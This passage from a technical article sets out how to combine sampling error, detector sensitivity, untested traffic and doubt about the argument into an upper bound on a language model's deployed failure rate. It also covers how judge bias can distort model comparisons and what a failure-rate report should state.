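A developer who wants one figure for a model's failure rate in use has to allow for sampling error, missed failures and untested inputs together. Suppose the detector flags none of a million test outputs. By the $3/n$ rule, the flagged rate on the test inputs is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Tests on labelled failures put the detector's sensitivity at 0.3 or more, so the true rate on the test inputs is below $3 \times 10^{-6}/0.3 = 10^{-5}$. Suppose also that 1% of real traffic is of a kind the test left out, and the developer assumes the model fails on at most one in 100 of those inputs.

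Write $s_L$ for the lower confidence limit on sensitivity, $g$ for the untested share of traffic and $h$ for the highest failure rate that the untested traffic could have. By the mixture formula, and assuming that the tested kinds fail as often in use as in the test,

$$p_{\text{dep}} \le (1-g)\,\frac{3}{n\,s_L} + g\,h = 0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 10^{-4} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

The combined upper bound is about 37 times the bound on the flagged rate. Untested traffic accounts for 91% of the combined bound, the allowance for missed failures for 6%, and the limited number of test outputs for 3%.

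False alarms don't appear in the formula because the detector flagged no outputs. If it had flagged one, the 3 would become 4.7, whether or not that flag was a false alarm.

### Measured and assumed figures

The developer counted the million unflagged outputs and measured the sensitivity. A detector that catches 10 of 20 labelled failures, for example, has a 95% lower limit of 0.30 on its sensitivity. Each of the two limits has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, even if the two errors are related. The bound of $10^{-5}$ therefore holds with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, the developer could calculate each limit at 97.5%. The 3 would become 3.7, the sensitivity limit would fall to 0.27, and the bound would rise to $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

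The 90% doesn't apply to the final $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, because the developer assumed the values of $g$ and $h$. Sorting a sample of real traffic could measure $g$, but only for kinds of input that someone can name. The cap $h$ matters even more. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that if a judge has no calibration data for some share of an agent's work, the range of possible success rates widens by that whole share unless outside knowledge limits the success rate there. Without the assumed cap, the developer's bound would be about 1%.

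The international safety standard IEC 61508 lists similar conditions for testing ordinary software. According to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, the standard requires test inputs distributed as in real operation, an adequate way to detect failures, and statistically independent test runs. The staged bound relaxes the conditions on inputs and detection but still needs independence. If the million outputs were 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 inputs, and each input either always failed or never did, the test could not support a bound on the flagged rate below 0.3%.

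Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let an assessor assign a probability to the test runs being dependent. In some of their scenarios, a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. This is plausibly because a long series of successes could also come from a system whose results cluster, in which case the series gives only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials.

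### Where more effort pays

The developer could run more tests, improve the detector or cover more kinds of input:

| Change | From tested traffic | From untested traffic | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $1.10 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Ten times more test outputs | $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Sensitivity limit of 0.9 | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $1.03 \times 10^{-4}$ |
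| Untested share of 0.1% | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All three | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.03 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Wider coverage lowers the bound by 82%, compared with 8% for nine million extra outputs and 6% for a much better detector. Once coverage has improved, ten times as many outputs would nearly halve the bound, from $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

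A detector reaches a sensitivity limit $s_L$ of 0.9 if, for example, it catches all of 29 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues propose allocating calibration labels adaptively to shorten the confidence interval. After a count of zero, every calibration label should go to a failure, since harmless calibration outputs don't affect $s_L$.

Testing the missing kind directly is cheaper than the table suggests. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound for tests with no failures in which the proportions of inputs differ from those in use. With $d_k$ for the share of real inputs of kind $k$ and $n_k$ for the number of test outputs of that kind, the flagged rate in use is, with 95% confidence, at most

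$$3 \times \max_k \frac{d_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose the developer adds 10,000 outputs of the missing kind, and the detector flags none of them. The ratio $d_k/n_k$ is about $10^{-6}$ for both the old and new inputs, so the flagged rate in use is at most $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Dividing by 0.3 gives a true rate of at most $10^{-5}$, provided the detector's sensitivity is also at least 0.3 on the new kind. The added outputs increase the amount of testing by one percent, lower the bound elevenfold, and remove the need to assume a value for $h$.

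Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests divided among five classes of input, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the upper bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class is ten percentage points more common than expected, the bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that class beforehand would have kept it to 0.22%.

### Doubt about the argument itself

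The staged bound is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Write $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

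A risk report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster $X$ if the report's argument $A$ is sound. In one example, the reported risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it. But Ord and colleagues point out that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

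A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. By one estimate, medical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital studies suggest dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though a wrong dose can be fatal.

Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculations. Software errors are calculation errors, and language-model tests depend on a lot of software. Lumivate's pass/fail gate had an error of this kind. It ignored the judge's scores, and no confidence interval for the failure rate would have accounted for that.

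Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on the same problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who is willing to say only that a system's failure rate is below $y$, with a remaining doubt of $x$. The worst case consistent with this statement is that the rate equals $y$ if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure the next time the system has to act is then at most

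$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

To claim a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ on this basis, the expert needs to be 99.91% sure that the rate is below $10^{-4}$. The confidence level of a statistical test can't be used as $1-x$, because it describes how often the method succeeds when its assumptions hold, and $x$ has to include the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

Assuming certain failure is often too gloomy. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace the 1 with a cap $z$, the highest failure rate that an assessor considers possible if the main claim is wrong. The bound becomes $(1-x)\,y + x\,z$. With a doubt of 1% and a cap of $10^{-3}$, the doubt adds $10^{-5}$ whatever the experiment found:

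| Bound from the experiment | Bound with the doubt included |
|---|---|
| $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The last row is their own example. Lowering the experimental bound a thousandfold, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$, reduces the overall bound by only about 9%. Lowering the doubt or the cap would reduce it more.

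A second argument can either support the main claim or limit the failure rate if that claim is false. If two arguments for the claim each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the added risk falls to $10^{-7}$. Two tests that use the same judge do not have independent errors. As a fallback, evidence that an output filter would keep the failure rate below $10^{-4}$ if the main claim were false would reduce the added risk to $10^{-6}$. Strigini (2025) notes that regulators like to see such fallback evidence, even though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

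### Whether safe operation removes the doubt

Failure-free operation makes the worst case less plausible. If an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below 0.05%, the chance of failure on first use is at most 1.05% by the 2011 formula. After 50 uses without a failure, this upper bound falls to 0.057%. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a similar result: an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees it run for some number of hours without failing, can expect about ten times as many further hours without a failure.

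These results assume that somebody would notice every failure. With a language model, a developer may doubt the detector. Suppose that before the test the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model fails on one output in 1,000 and the detector catches only one in 100 of those failures. In that scenario, a million outputs would produce ten flags on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. A million unflagged outputs therefore reduce the probability of this scenario from 1% to about one in two million. If the 1% scenario is instead that the detector catches none of those failures, its probability stays at 1% however many outputs go unflagged.

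### Are such bounds too loose to use?

One objection is that a bound built from worst cases will nearly always be too high to guide a decision. Bishop and colleagues said in 2011 that their own formula is too conservative to be useful until it accounts for failure-free operation. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, pointed out that a claim of $10^{-5}$ would require more than 99.999% confidence, and that nobody would believe an expert who professed to be that confident.

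A loose bound can be enough if the decision doesn't need a tight one. The software-based protection system for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests with about 5,000 simulated demands supported it.

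Such a bound is less useful to a developer choosing between two models, because both may get the same $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The usual reply is that comparing them on the same inputs needs weaker assumptions, since the detector's sensitivity cancels if it is the same for both.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models on safety in different countries, offers some support for this reply. Its researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which they flipped judge labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreements. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. However, the researchers note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

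Sensitivity that differs between the models is a bias of that kind. Suppose model A fails on $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of inputs and model B on $10^{-5}$, and the detector catches 30% of A's failures and 80% of B's, with no false alarms:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Flagged rate | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ |

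Model A fails twice as often as the other model but appears safer. More testing makes this worse, because with 14 million outputs from each model, the measured difference reaches two standard errors in the wrong direction and would be mistaken for a real one.

A judge's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. They also cite a report that two kinds of judge often classified safe responses in a style peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found smaller models' outputs slightly harder to judge than larger models'. When Fiedler repeated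 his biology comparison with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, Youden's $J$ was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other, a wider gap than with the first judge.

Judges may miss more of an agent's successes when its runs are longer. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest runs but 18% to 48% in the longest. An agent that takes more steps could therefore look worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

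Ameur and colleagues also derive how far a corrected rate will be off when a tester borrows the judge's error rates, $s_0$ and $f_0$, from other agents. Applied to failures, the error is

$$B = \frac{p\,(s - s_0) + (1-p)(f - f_0)}{s_0 - f_0}$$

The corrected rates put two models in the wrong order exactly when the difference between their errors $B$ is larger than the true gap between their failure rates and has the opposite sign. Errors in the false-positive rate matter most when failures are rare, so comparing models that rarely fail requires either that the detector have nearly the same false-positive rate on both models or that people read the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms.

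Once the false alarms are removed, comparing two models requires only a limit on how much the detector's sensitivity differs between them. If neither sensitivity is more than twice the other, a model with three times as many real flagged failures fails between 1.5 and 6 times as often. Assuming such a limit is much weaker than assuming a known sensitivity, and a developer can check it by labelling failures from both models.

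Testing both models on the same inputs doesn't account for untested traffic. Suppose model A fails on $10^{-5}$ of tested inputs and model B fails on half as many. On the untested 1% of traffic, A fails at a rate of $10^{-4}$ and B at $10^{-2}$. B's failure rate is half of A's in the test, but across all traffic it is about $10^{-4}$, nearly ten times A's.

### What to report with a failure rate

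The event needs a precise definition, including the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older attack got one response.

They also recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. Software engineers measure reliability on the deployment distribution, which they call the "operational profile". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to language models instead of using a benchmark score.

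For the staged example, a report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Usable instructions for making a poison gas, in one answer sampled at the product's normal settings |
| Detector and threshold | Named judge model and version, with its instructions; flags scores of 0.75 or more |
| Count | No flags in one million outputs, each from a different input |
| Sensitivity | 10 of 20 labelled failures caught, 95% lower limit 0.30; failures written by testers |
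| Inputs | Random sample of chat messages from September 2026, without attached files |
| Assumptions | Real failures are as easy to detect as the labelled ones; conversations with files make up 1% of traffic and fail at most one time in 100; other traffic has not changed since September |
| Result | At most $10^{-5}$ on the tested kinds of input, with at least 90% confidence; at most $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ in use if the assumptions about traffic also hold |

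A reader who thinks that conversations with files make up 5% of traffic can replace the 1% in these entries and get a bound of about $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$.
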